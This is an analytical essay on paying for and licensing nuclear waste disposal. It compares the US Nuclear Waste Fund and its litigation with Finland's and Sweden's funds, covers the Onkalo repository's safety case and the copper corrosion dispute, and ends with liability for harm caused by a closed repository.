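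Whether the fees saved anything for later generations depends on what Congress did with them. If the $750 million collected in one year reduced government borrowing from the public by the same amount, the national debt would be smaller today, and taxpayers could afford to pay the money back when the repository needs it. But the fees also made the deficit look smaller, and Congress may have spent more as a result. In that case, later taxpayers must repay the money without the benefit of a smaller debt. Economists have the same argument about the Social Security trust fund, and I doubt that anyone can settle it for a fund this small.

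The more immediate obstacle is that the Department cannot spend money from the fund until Congress passes an appropriation, a law that releases a stated sum for a stated use. Congress has usually counted this spending against its limits on annual appropriations. The fees came in automatically while they lasted, but they did not raise those limits. A member of Congress who wanted $1 billion for Yucca Mountain therefore had to take it from other programmes, even though the fund held $51 billion.

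Congress releases $12.04 million a year. At that rate, and with no further interest, the balance would last more than 4,000 years. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Oversight FY 2026 Congressional Justification* lists the money's uses: guarding and maintaining the Yucca Mountain site, managing the investments, administering the contracts, paying lawyers and auditors, and keeping the old licensing data available.

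A reasonable argument for making Congress vote is that the programme had already spent billions on a first repository that doesn't exist, and an agency with free access to the whole fund might have spent much more before anyone stopped it. The argument against is that a repository takes decades of steady spending, while annual votes suit work that can stop and start. Several expert panels have recommended a separate organisation that would receive the fees directly and work only on nuclear waste, but Congress has not created one.

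### Paying for being late

Utilities that had expected to hand over their fuel in 1998 had to build storage for it, usually steel and concrete casks on a guarded pad beside the reactor. When they sued, the Department argued that it owed nothing until it had a repository, and the courts disagreed. In *Northern States Power v. DOE* (1997), the appeals court in Washington also barred the Department from treating the missing repository as an "unavoidable delay", which the contract would have excused. But the court declined to order the Department to collect the fuel, and left the utilities to claim damages for breach of contract.

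The government then tried to pay out of the waste fund. In 2000 the Department settled with one utility, PECO Energy of Pennsylvania, by letting it reduce its future fees to cover its storage costs. Other utilities objected that their own contributions would pay for the Department's failure. In *Alabama Power v. DOE* (2002) a federal appeals court in Atlanta agreed with them. The Act allows spending from the fund only on the disposal programme, which does not include storing fuel at reactors when the government has failed to collect it.

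Damages therefore come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account that pays claims against the government. This creates strange incentives, because Congress must vote to spend money on a repository, while the damages for not having one are paid without a vote. The fund paid $500 million in damages for uncollected fuel in fiscal 2024 and $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2025 damages were about fifty times what the government spent that year on the programme meant to collect the fuel.

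*Alabama Power* protected the fund's purpose, and I think the court was right, but as a result the beneficiary-pays principle no longer holds for storage. Taxpayers now pay for it, including people in states without reactors and people born after the deadline passed.

The Department's financial report gives the latest count. It has settled 45 suits with utilities that own 86 percent of the reactors in dispute, and those settlements have cost $8.9 billion. Another 63 judgments have cost $3.3 billion, and 16 cases are still pending. The remaining bill has risen over time:

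| Financial year | Estimated damages still to pay, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 34.1 to 41 |
| 2024 | 37.6 to 44.5 |
| 2025 | 38.6 to 44.3 |

The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gives the two earlier ranges. Adding the $12.2 billion already paid brings the total to between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion. The government thus expects to pay about as much for the delay as it has saved for disposing of the waste.

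Even this figure is optimistic, because the Department assumes that it will open a central store for spent fuel, which it planned in 2024 to do by 2046. Congress would have to change the 1982 Act and keep providing money, and it has done neither. How long reactors run also matters, since a reactor that operates for 80 years instead of 60 produces more fuel to store.

### A weaker promise for new reactors

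In the late 2000s, when companies were planning new reactors, the Department rewrote the standard contract for them. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) describes the changes. The Department had published the original contract for public comment in 1983, but it did not publish the amended text in the government's official journal and seems never to have explained its reasons.

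The new deadline comes ten years after a reactor's last operating licence expires. A typical reactor has a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so the government does not have to finish collecting its fuel until about 70 years after the reactor starts up. If the Department misses that date too, it owes at most $5 million a year in damages, in 2008 dollars. It owes nothing for delays beyond its control, which now explicitly include "acts or inaction of Congress".

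The cap may matter least of these changes, although it looks the harshest. Adjusted for inflation, it is about $7.6 million today. The Judgment Fund paid an average of $800 million a year over the last two financial years, which is very roughly $11 million a year for each of the 75 storage sites. A capped payment would cover most of that.

The clause about Congress is much more serious. Congress decides where a repository may go and how much money the Department gets, so almost any future failure will involve some inaction by Congress. In 1997 the court stopped the Department from using its lack of a repository as an excuse, and the amended contract comes close to restoring that excuse.

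The long delay weakens the promise further. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a penalty due in 70 years counts for about an eighth as much as the same penalty due today. The penalty is capped at $7.6 million a year, so it is worth less than $1 million a year to an official deciding now whether to start a disposal programme. That official will have died decades before anyone can collect it.

The change protects later taxpayers from another $50 billion bill and gives the owner of a new reactor notice to expect decades of storage and set money aside. A company that did so would follow the beneficiary-pays principle better than the old contracts do. But the owner may not exist in the 2090s, and the US government, unlike Sweden's, is collecting nothing for disposal in the meantime because its fee is still zero. Bowen and Ponangi expect the fuel to more or less stay where it is, leaving future generations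 to deal with it. They ask Congress to at least hold a hearing on the contract, and point out that it is odd to push for many new reactors while offering their owners a worse deal on the waste.

### Asking for volunteers

On 28 January 2026 the Department of Energy tried a different approach and asked states whether they would like to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. These could combine uranium enrichment, fuel manufacturing, spent fuel reprocessing and waste disposal. According to the Department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), the campuses could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs.

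The response was better than the history of Yucca Mountain would suggest. Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. In July the Department signed non-binding agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, and in September it added West Virginia. On 1 December it chose Oklahoma, Utah and Tennessee to start drafting host agreements, according to The Oklahoma City Focal's *Oklahoma Lands Federal Nuclear Innovation Campus* (2026). Final site decisions will follow. Idaho was not chosen, though its officials were still in contact with the Department, according to Erblat and Merzbach's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

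A state that asks for a facility is much less likely to spend thirty years fighting it. But the offer combines an unpopular repository with several popular facilities, and a state may want the factories and have second thoughts about the repository. It would be easy to build the enrichment plant first and put off the repository, which would still be needed even with reprocessing.

Money for the campuses faces the same obstacle. In its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy asks to use the waste fund for campus activities that fit the 1982 Act, but the total it requests is the usual $12.04 million. Acharya (2026), in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*, reports that the White House will need support from Congress to go further. Meanwhile, Nevada's two senators have proposed a law to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, which Portuondo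 (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, notes is in line with the administration's plans. If the bill passes before another state has signed a binding agreement, the United States will have $51 billion for a repository but no site where the law allows it to build one.

### Finland's fund and its loans

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 requires the companies that made the waste, TVO and Fortum, to plan, build and pay for disposal themselves. They can't send spent fuel abroad instead, as Fortum's predecessor had been doing with Russia, because a 1994 amendment banned its export. A ministry oversees the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which is kept outside the ordinary state budget and holds money as security in case the companies don't finish.

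Under the 1987 Act, which parliament voted in 2026 to replace, the ministry estimated each year what it would cost to deal with all the waste each company had produced so far and to dismantle its plants, as if the reactors stopped running at the end of that year. It then set a target for each company's share of the fund. A company below its target paid in the difference, and a company above it got the excess back. Companies had to provide collateral for any part of the estimated cost that the target didn't cover.

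The estimate used current prices and, unlike the Swedish one, no discount rate, so a company had to cover the bill in full. This is expensive for the company, but it avoids the kind of argument over expected returns that moved the Swedish fee by two öre.

The Finnish fund does not normally pay for the work. The companies pay Posiva out of their own income, and when they finish part of the job, their estimated cost falls and the fund returns money. Take a company with a target of €1,000 million that has already paid in that amount. Over a year its reactors produce fuel that will cost €30 million to deal with, and it completes work on the repository worth €80 million. Its new target is

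1,000 + 30 − 80 = €950 million,

so it gets €50 million back. If it had done no work, it would have owed another €30 million. A company can recover its money only by reducing what is left to do. An American utility's contributions never depended on whether the government had dug anything.

For most of the history of Finland's fund, a company could borrow back up to 75 percent of its share if it provided full security, and the state could borrow the rest, so hardly any of the money was in outside investments. TVO passed its loans on to its shareholders. This kept nuclear electricity cheap, because the companies could use most of the money they had set aside. But the fund earned very little when interest rates fell close to zero in the 2010s, and a reform around 2020 reduced the lending and let the fund invest more widely.

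The larger objection is that a fund should not lend to the firm whose failure it exists to cover. Finland has never faced such a bankruptcy, but if a company with a share of €1,000 million borrowed €750 million and then went bankrupt, the fund would have €250 million of that share left, plus whatever it recovered from the security. If the security is a guarantee from a shareholder that sells electricity in the same market, the shareholder may fail at the same time.

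The American fund has the same flaw to a greater degree, because the government that owes the disposal has borrowed all the money. Nobody expects the Treasury to default, since it is a far safer borrower than a power company, but that doesn't ensure the money will be spent on disposal. Finland's ministry can insist on repayment because the lenders and borrowers are different people, whereas Congress controls both sides of the American loan and has no reason to demand repayment from itself.

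### Who can make the custodian act

TVO and Fortum have been profitable for most of this period and would probably have paid for a repository without a fund, as long as the law still required one. It is therefore unclear from Finland's success alone whether Onkalo was built because of the fund or because of the legal duty. The American case is more informative because the fund had plenty of money but the duty to build a repository was not effectively enforced. The money was not enough to settle on a site, win Nevada's consent or make later Congresses keep an earlier one's promise.

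The legal restriction on the Nuclear Waste Fund has had some effect. Congress has never changed the law to spend the balance on something else, and *Alabama Power* kept the Department of Energy from using it to pay damages. If Utah or Tennessee agreed to host a repository, the fund would already hold much of the money needed, though probably not all of it. In 2008 the Department estimated the full cost of the Yucca Mountain programme at about $96 billion in 2007 prices, including what it had already spent.

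The law gave the people who had paid the money a way to defend it. Utilities recovered their storage costs under their contracts, and state regulators, acting for customers, got the fee stopped. In Maine, customers paid $252 million into the fund for the state's only nuclear plant, which closed in 1997. The plant has since been dismantled, but its spent fuel is still there in casks, and the owners can sue for the cost of guarding it. People who might live beside those casks in 300 years have no contract, and no court has ordered the government to move the casks.

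## Licensing and closing a repository at Onkalo

Finland set dates for its repository in 1983, four years before a law obliged its power companies to build one. According to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001), the government wanted a suitable site by the end of 2000 and plans detailed enough for a construction licence by the end of 2010. Its 1983 licences for TVO's reactors also required the company to prepare for disposal to begin in about 2020. In 1991 and 1995 the ministry made the timetable binding on both power companies.

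| Step | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a site | End of 2000 | December 2000 |
| Submit plans for a construction licence | End of 2010 | December 2012 |
| Begin disposal | About 2020 | Not yet begun at the end of November 2026 |

The companies are therefore running about seven years late. The American government, which set its own deadline in 1982, is almost 29 years late.

### A veto for the municipality

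The first permission Posiva needed was a decision in principle, in which the government judges whether a project is "in the overall interest of society". By law, the government could consider that question only if the host municipality was in favour and nothing had emerged to suggest the facility would be unsafe.

Posiva applied in May 1999, after studying four sites and choosing Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. It sent a summary of the project to every household in Eurajoki and the neighbouring municipalities. The Eurajoki council voted in favour by 20 to 7. The government approved the application in December 2000, and Parliament confirmed the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

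Eurajoki could have stopped the project, whereas Congress was able to override Nevada's objection. But Eurajoki had less reason to refuse because it already had two reactors and most of Finland's spent fuel. Posiva listed favourable local attitudes among its reasons for choosing the site. A municipality without a power plant might well have voted against the project. The veto also applies only to the decision in principle, so a later council could not withdraw its consent.

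The decision committed the state to very little. It allowed Posiva to dig research tunnels and plan for about 4,000 tonnes of uranium. It would have lapsed if Posiva had not applied for a construction licence within 15 years, and it gave the company no right to compensation if the government later refused one. That clause was useful because a government is less likely to refuse a licence if it has to compensate the applicant.

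Posiva applied in December 2012 for a licence to build a repository for 9,000 tonnes of used fuel. The government granted the licence in November 2015 for 6,500 tonnes, excluding fuel from a further reactor that TVO had planned but never built. According to World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository*, the government told Posiva to analyse transport risks, environmental effects and whether the fuel could be retrieved in its next application.

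### The review that ran late

Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021. The regulator, STUK, began its review in May 2022. The ministry wanted an answer by the end of 2023 but had to extend the deadline in stages to June 2026. STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026.

Much of the delay came from Posiva. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reports that in 2025 the company's documents still had gaps, and that it had to rewrite others because its plans had changed. STUK had not yet received most of the test reports for systems important to safety, and had put Posiva's organisation under closer supervision in the autumn of 2024. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports a more serious problem by late 2025, which was that STUK had found uncertainties in the safety case and still had to analyse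 their effect on long-term safety.

STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That doesn't prove their conclusion is right, but the regulator kept a nearly finished plant waiting for more than two and a half years, which it would hardly have done if its approval had been a formality.

STUK also proposed conditions: an earlier periodic safety assessment, an update of the long-term safety case and additions to some of Posiva's plans (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026).

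### What the licence allows

The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026. According to World Nuclear News, Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, which will fill about 3,300 canisters. It may also bury up to 1,500 cubic metres of less radioactive waste and small amounts of waste from Finnish hospitals and research institutes. Within ten years, Posiva must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated justification of long-term safety.

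Posiva applied for a term ending in 2070, and Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reports that the licence runs until then. That is too short to bury all 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year, so even if it started in 2027 and kept up that pace, it would have buried only about 2,600 by the end of 2070. It expects to continue into the 2120s. A government that takes office in the 2060s will therefore have to decide whether the work should go on. The Finnish Parliament's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), a committee report on the new Nuclear Energy Act, explains that the reform allows an operating licence to be extended if the legal conditions are met.

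Disposal has not begun. On 26 August 2026 Posiva drilled the first hole meant for real fuel, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, but all trials up to 30 November used empty or dummy canisters. According to Joule Post, disposal should start in the first half of 2027, after STUK's final inspection.

### How a safety case covers 100,000 years

Nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years. Posiva has to combine experiments that last a few years or decades with models and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. STUK (2015), the regulator's assessment for the construction licence, describes the version that Posiva submitted in 2012. The method has roughly five steps:

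1. Posiva gives each barrier a job and a target. The copper has to stay watertight, for example, and the clay has to keep water from moving.
2. It describes how the site will change. The land at Olkiluoto is still rising by about six millimetres a year because the last ice sheet no longer weighs it down, so parts of today's seabed will become fields and lakes where people could dig wells.
3. It writes scenarios. There is a base scenario, there are variants in which things go somewhat worse, and there are disturbances such as earthquakes and drilling.
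4. For each scenario it calculates how much radioactive material escapes, how fast it reaches the surface and what dose people get.
5. It compares the results with the dose limit of 0.1 mSv a year or, for the distant future, with the limits on releases.

The base scenario assumes that one canister leaves the factory with an undetected defect and that everything else works as planned, because if no canister failed there would be no doses or releases to calculate. Posiva calculated radiation doses for the first 10,000 years and radioactive releases after that.

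| What goes wrong | When | Result | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defective canister, or a mild variant | After 10,000 years | Releases | About 10,000 times below |
| Barriers work worse than planned | After 10,000 years | Releases | About 1,000 times below |
| Rock movement breaks a canister | 200 years | Up to 3 mSv a year | 30 times above, if it happens |
| Rock movement breaks a canister | 40,000 or 155,000 years | Releases | About 10 times below |
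| A canister's iron insert corrodes fast and someone uses a well | About 17,000 years | 0.004 mSv a year | 25 times below 0.1 mSv |
| A drill hits a canister | 1,000 years | Expected dose of 0.003 mSv a year | About 30 times below 0.1 mSv |

The first two rows are reassuring, with margins so wide that a tenfold error in the model would hardly matter. The other rows depend much more on how likely the event is.

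An early rock movement would give the most exposed people 3 mSv a year, somewhat more than the average person gets from natural radiation. Posiva still meets the limit, an expected dose of 0.1 mSv a year, because such a movement is improbable. If its chance is below 1 in 30, the expected dose is below 3 × 1/30 = 0.1 mSv a year.

The drilling case relies on probability even more. Posiva used a probability of one in ten million, and the largest expected dose came out at 0.003 mSv. If it simply multiplied the two, the dose to the driller would be

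0.003 / 0.0000001 = 30,000 mSv,

several times what normally kills a person. Posiva didn't calculate what would happen if someone drilled between 200 and 1,000 years after closure, when the fuel is more dangerous still. STUK accepted this because it thought that such an accident was very unlikely.

The rows for 40,000 and 155,000 years also rely on averaging, which Finnish rules allow over periods of up to 1,000 years. If most of a leak came out within a single century, averaging it over 1,000 years would make the release rate look ten times smaller, which is roughly the size of the margin below the limit. People living in that century could be exposed to a release near or above the limit, although the repository would still comply.

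Ice ages are the main reason to worry about rock movements so far ahead. An ice sheet two or three kilometres thick pushes the ground down, and when it melts the rock rises and old faults can slip. Faults that slipped this way in Lapland about 10,000 years ago left steps in the ground several metres high. Posiva avoids placing canisters where large fractures cross the rock, because a canister can survive only a small slip. Meltwater also threatens the bentonite clay around the canisters, because it contains very little salt, and in such water the clay can break up into tiny particles that drift away through cracks. Posiva therefore calculated a case in which a rock movement breaks a canister and the clay around it also erodes.

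STUK commissioned separate calculations of Posiva's cases, which gave much the same results. These are a good check on the arithmetic, but they can't show whether Posiva missed a scenario. STUK was more critical of how Posiva had chosen its scenarios. Posiva had looked for ways a canister might fail, but STUK thought it should also have examined, for each barrier, what would happen if a target was missed. Most of the targets had no measurable criterion, so it was hard to tell whether a barrier such as the clay was performing well enough. STUK judged the case sufficient to start building and told Posiva to fix these faults before it applied to operate.

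A safety case can allow for failed canisters. SKB's *Radionuclide Transport Report*, a joint study with Posiva of a design variant with horizontal canisters, includes the possibility that one or more will fail within a million years, though most should remain intact for a very long time.

### The dispute over copper

If many canisters failed early, those margins would shrink quickly. The design relies on the fact that pure copper hardly reacts with oxygen-free water. Lumps of natural copper have survived in rock for hundreds of millions of years.

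In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen, which would mean that the metal was taking oxygen from the water itself. *Corrosion of Copper by Water*, which he published with Peter Szakálos and a colleague in 2007, reported hydrogen at a pressure of about a thousandth of an atmosphere, far more than the known reaction allows. Hultquist had also left copper in two flasks of water for some fifteen years, one sealed with palladium, which lets hydrogen escape, and the other with platinum, which doesn't. Only the copper under the palladium visibly corroded.

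SKB paid for similar experiments at Uppsala University with extremely clean copper, and the researchers found no hydrogen they could attribute to corrosion. Hydrogen can also seep out of the copper or a steel vessel, and a slow leak of air might explain the flask. Hultquist and Szakálos did not accept this.

SKB also argued that the reaction would do little harm in a repository even if it was real, and a rough calculation supports this. By the critics' own account the reaction stops once the hydrogen around the copper reaches that pressure. It can then continue only as fast as hydrogen leaks away through the clay. The depth of copper lost in a time t is about

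depth = 2 × V × D × c × t / L,

where V is the volume of one mole of copper (7.1 cubic centimetres), D measures how easily hydrogen moves through the clay, c is the concentration of hydrogen at the copper surface and L is the thickness of the clay, 35 centimetres. The factor of 2 is there because each hydrogen molecule uses up two copper atoms. A plausible D is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, and a thousandth of an atmosphere gives a c of about 0.0008 moles per cubic metre. Over a million years the copper then loses about 0.12 millimetres, and the shell is 50 millimetres thick. The pressure would have to be some 400 times higher for the reaction to eat through it.

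The formula assumes that the clay stays in place and that the copper corrodes evenly, and neither is certain. Groundwater contains sulphide, which everyone agrees attacks copper even without oxygen. If the clay has eroded, sulphide reaches the metal much faster. Corrosion can also form small pits, or cracks where the metal is under stress, and a pit can go through the shell while the average loss of copper is still tiny.

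These were the questions that decided the legal argument in Sweden. SKB applied in March 2011 to build the repository at Forsmark, and foreign experts reviewed its safety case for the Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012). Two Swedish bodies then had to advise the government, and on 23 January 2018 they gave opposite answers. The radiation safety authority recommended approval. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka, outside Stockholm, concluded that the project was permissible only if SKB produced more evidence about the copper. It listed five uncertainties:

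- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- cracking caused by sulphide and stress
- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness

The court and the authority reviewed much the same research and disagreed mostly about the burden of proof. Under the Environmental Code, the applicant has to show that the activity is safe, and the court had heard SKB and its critics argue against each other. The authority was applying a nuclear law that requires SKB to get further approval before digging, trial operation and regular operation, so it could leave some questions for later.

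The calculation above suggests that the first item on the list was the least important, even though it had caused the most public argument. The court had stronger grounds for concern about pitting and cracking, which depend on local conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The operators of a repository meant to last 100,000 years cannot rely on trial operation to reveal a problem.

SKB sent in more material in 2019, and the authority stood by its advice. Östhammar, the host municipality, which also had a veto, voted in favour in October 2020. The government approved the project on 27 January 2022, World Nuclear News reported in *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*, and SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025. Ministers made the final decision on a disputed scientific question, but because of the court's objection, SKB had to answer the critics in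 writing first.

Finland held no such court hearing. In 2015 STUK listed the copper's corrosion resistance and mechanical strength among the points Posiva still had to clear up, and the government let construction begin. Licensing in steps makes sense only if the state can still refuse at a later step, and refusing gets more expensive every year. In 2001 the state could have stopped Posiva at almost no cost, but by 2026 the company had dug its first five disposal tunnels and built the encapsulation plant.

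The same logic applies to the update due within ten years. Posiva will have buried fewer than 600 canisters by then, less than a fifth of the total. If new research on copper gave bad results, Posiva could stop placing canisters, but somebody would have to decide whether to dig up those already buried.

### Getting the fuel back out

Posiva has shown that it could retrieve canisters from the repository. Finland's 1999 safety rules required that future generations be able to reopen the repository if new technology made that sensible. A 2008 decree dropped the requirement, but Posiva kept to it because the decision in principle still bound the company. Posiva and SKB have tested using salt water to remove the swollen clay around a canister. STUK found that the method worked and that keeping retrieval possible did not make the repository less safe.

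Retrieval gets harder in stages. While a tunnel is open, a crew can reverse the steps that placed the canister. Once Posiva has filled the tunnel with clay and sealed it with a concrete plug, a crew has to dig back in. After final closure it would also have to reopen the access tunnels, and STUK expects retrieval at that stage to take considerable money and labour. The rock will be warm from the fuel. The retrieval method also relies on the canister still being tight, so it is least reliable after a leak, when people would most need it.

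Making the fuel easier to retrieve for legitimate purposes also makes it easier to steal. Spent fuel contains a mixture of plutonium isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-240, makes the mixture harder to use in a bomb. Plutonium-240 has a half-life of about 6,600 years, compared with 24,000 years for plutonium-239, the isotope useful in weapons. If a canister starts with two parts of plutonium-239 to one of plutonium-240, the ratio after 20,000 years is about nine to one. The fission products that make fresh spent fuel deadly to handle will have largely decayed long before then. STUK therefore expected international inspectors to remain interested in the site after closure.

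### Records and markers

Anyone who wants to reopen or avoid the repository has to know that it is there. Posiva must keep its fuel data for the state, and Finnish law also allows STUK to forbid drilling and similar work on the land above.

The safety case gives no credit for any of this beyond the first 200 years, after which operators have to allow for accidental drilling. Two centuries is a modest guess about how long an archive or a land register will last, but Finland has been independent for little more than one. It is still the right kind of assumption, because the calculations hold even if a war destroys the records next century, and people near Onkalo are safer than calculated if the records survive for longer.

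The United States has given the most thought to physical markers, for a repository in New Mexico that holds waste from nuclear weapons production. In 1993 expert panels proposed earthworks, fields of giant spikes and messages in several languages. In the 1980s the linguist Thomas Sebeok had suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through ritual and legend. People often dig up monuments, though, and robbers emptied most of the pharaohs' tombs despite the warnings on them.

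An unmarked site with nothing worth mining may be safer than a marked one over tens of thousands of years, because a random borehole is very unlikely to hit a canister. For the first few centuries, written records are clearly better. A Nuclear Energy Agency project on the question, which ran from 2011 to 2018, favoured using several methods at once, with archives in more than one place and a short summary that non-experts could read. This costs very little, and a copy abroad would survive many disasters that could destroy the Finnish one.

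### Leaving no burden or leaving a choice

In 2000 the Finnish government justified disposal partly on the grounds that waste from the existing generation should not "constitute a burden or impose a management obligation to future generations". The same decision required Posiva to plan for reopening the repository. These aims conflict, because somebody has to keep reopening possible.

The conflict comes down to how long the tunnels should stay open, and part of it is a matter of cost. Suppose that pumping, ventilating and guarding them costs G a year, that retrieving fuel from open tunnels is cheaper than from closed ones by an amount S, and that in any given year there is a chance p that people will decide they need the fuel back. Another year is worth paying for if

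p × S > G.

If G is €10 million and S is €2 billion, p has to be above 0.5 percent, or one decision to retrieve every 200 years. That seems high for a repository working as planned, but quite reasonable for the first decades of a design nobody has used before. The formula also leaves out the danger that the guarding stops while the tunnels are open. This danger grows the longer people wait, which is a reason to close the tunnels earlier.

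Finland's timetable fits this fairly well. The access tunnels will stay open for about a century because Posiva needs them for the work, so people can correct mistakes during the period when they are most likely to find them. But the claim about leaving no burden is weaker than it sounds, because three or four generations will have to dig the tunnels, weld the canisters and regulate Posiva, and most of those workers are not yet born. The present generation can truthfully say only that it has chosen a site, tested a method and set aside money. People who never voted on Onkalo will decide in the 2120s whether to fill in the last tunnel, and they can still refuse if they have found a problem with the copper canisters by then.

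## Providing for people who are harmed anyway

Suppose SKB seals the repository at Forsmark in the 2090s, one canister has a bad weld, and in 2500 a farmer who drinks from a nearby well develops cancer. A safety case allows for a failure like this, as long as the dose stays low, but the farmer will still want somebody to pay for her treatment. To win compensation in court, she would have to find someone legally liable, show that the repository made her ill, and bring her claim in time.

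### Who is responsible after closure

In both Finland and Sweden, responsibility for a closed repository passes from the companies to the state. Under Finland's 1987 Act, the companies must first pay the state a lump sum for monitoring the site afterwards.

Sweden settled the question only in 2020, after it came up in the licensing review of Forsmark. The amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2020), took effect on 1 November that year. SKB needs the government's permission to seal the repository for good. Once SKB has met the conditions, the government sets the date on which the repository counts as sealed, and from then on the state is responsible for the repository and the waste. Under a separate clause, if an operator disappears before closure and nobody else can be held to the safety duties, the state takes them on until a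 new licence holder can.

The transfer makes sense, since few companies last 400 years. But the state also takes on the financial risk, at about the time the Swedish fund returns any leftover money to the reactor owners. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Deep Geological Repositories and Nuclear Liability* (2023) reports that some experts think the state should receive an adequate fee for accepting liability, so that the polluter still pays. The lump sum in the Finnish Act is for monitoring, not injuries.

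The Swedish amendment is about safety and contains nothing on paying victims. For that, the farmer would have to rely on nuclear liability law.

### What the Paris Convention offers

Finland and Sweden both belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty among 16 mostly western European countries on compensation for nuclear accidents. Its members wanted victims to be paid without long disputes over who was at fault, and they also wanted to keep claims from ruining the industry. A major revision took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. The main rules are in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022):

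| Rule | Effect on the farmer |
|---|---|
| The operator is liable without fault | She need not show that anybody made a mistake |
| Nobody but the operator is liable | She cannot sue the company that made the canister |
| The operator's liability must be at least €700 million per incident, or €70 million at a low-risk site | Either sum would probably cover a village |
| The state pays if the operator's insurance falls short, up to at least €700 million | A failed insurer does not end her claim |
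| The operator is not liable for damage directly due to war or insurrection | She gets nothing if a war breaks the repository open |
| Claims lapse after 30 years for death or injury and 10 years for other damage | Her claim may lapse before she is born |

The definition of a nuclear incident includes damage from releases within the legal limits, so the state could not defend itself against her claim by showing that the repository met its dose limit.

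Under a 1984 decision, the convention covered repositories only until closure. Since 2022 it has covered closed ones too, and it is the only nuclear liability treaty that does so expressly. The others, one of which the United States has joined, are unclear about whether they cover closed repositories. In a non-binding opinion in 2018, a group of experts advising the IAEA concluded that those treaties cannot apply once a repository has no operator, and that the state that agreed to the closure would "implicitly be expected" to take responsibility.

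Even under the Paris Convention, the farmer needs an operator to sue, and an operator is whoever the authorities have designated or recognised as one. The Nuclear Energy Agency therefore advises governments to make clear in law who the operator is at every stage, including after closure. It also discusses excluding closed repositories from the convention, which members may do where the risk is small. Members can already exclude some low-level waste sites if no scenario in the safety assessment gives a neighbour more than 1 mSv a year. Onkalo would fail that test because Posiva's scenario of early rock movement gives a dose of up to 3 mSv a year, though the agency thinks that repositories may need different criteria. The farmer would be worse off under an exclusion, because ordinary law might require her to prove fault four centuries after the event.

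### A deadline made for sudden accidents

The 30 years run from the date of the incident, which is easy to determine for a reactor accident but not for a slow leak. Suppose the canister corrodes through in 2300 and the leak takes 200 years to reach the well. If the incident was the canister corroding through, the farmer's claim lapsed in 2330, more than a century before she was born. But the convention also counts a "series of occurrences having the same origin" as one incident, so her lawyer could argue that the 30 years do not start while the leak continues. The Nuclear Energy Agency concedes that it may be difficult to tell whether the period has expired.

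A country may set a longer period if it arranges cover for the later claims. It may also require victims to sue within three years of learning about the damage and who is liable for it. Insurers already struggle to cover claims over 30 years. Some national markets do not cover deaths and injuries that appear more than ten years after an accident, and some do not cover gradual releases. In Britain, the revision raised operators' maximum liability from £140 million to €700 million at once, but Dobson expected in a legal briefing that the longer period for injury claims would have the largest effect.

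The American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, has more generous time limits. After a reactor accident, the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and the country's reactor owners share further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. For accidents that the government classes as extraordinary, victims can sue within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, however long ago the accident was. The Department of Energy also protects its waste contractors against claims, and where the Nuclear Waste Fund pays for their work, the compensation comes from that fund too. In principle, American victims could be paid from money that electricity customers set aside. But the Department's authority to sign such agreements ends in 2065, and no American repository is likely to have closed by then.

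### Showing that the leak caused the illness

The farmer's hardest task would be to prove the cause. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer at some point anyway. If she falls ill, the probability that the repository is to blame is

added risk / (added risk + ordinary risk).

At Finland's limit of 0.1 mSv a year, 70 years of exposure add a risk of about 0.04 percent. The probability that the leak caused her cancer is then 0.0004 / 0.4004, or about one in a thousand.

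Courts often ask whether radiation more likely than not caused a cancer, which would require the added risk to exceed the ordinary 40 percent lifetime risk. By the straight-line formula for radiation risk, that takes about 7,300 mSv over a lifetime, or roughly 100 mSv every year, a thousand times the Finnish limit. Seventy years at the 3 mSv a year in Posiva's rock movement case would add only 1.2 percentage points, and the probability that radiation caused a given cancer would be about 3 percent. If a thousand people lived near such a leak, about twelve would get cancer because of it, and none of them could win in court under this test.

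Lost records would make this worse. Once people had forgotten the repository, nobody would have a reason to connect a contaminated well with it, and the farmer might never learn that she had a claim.

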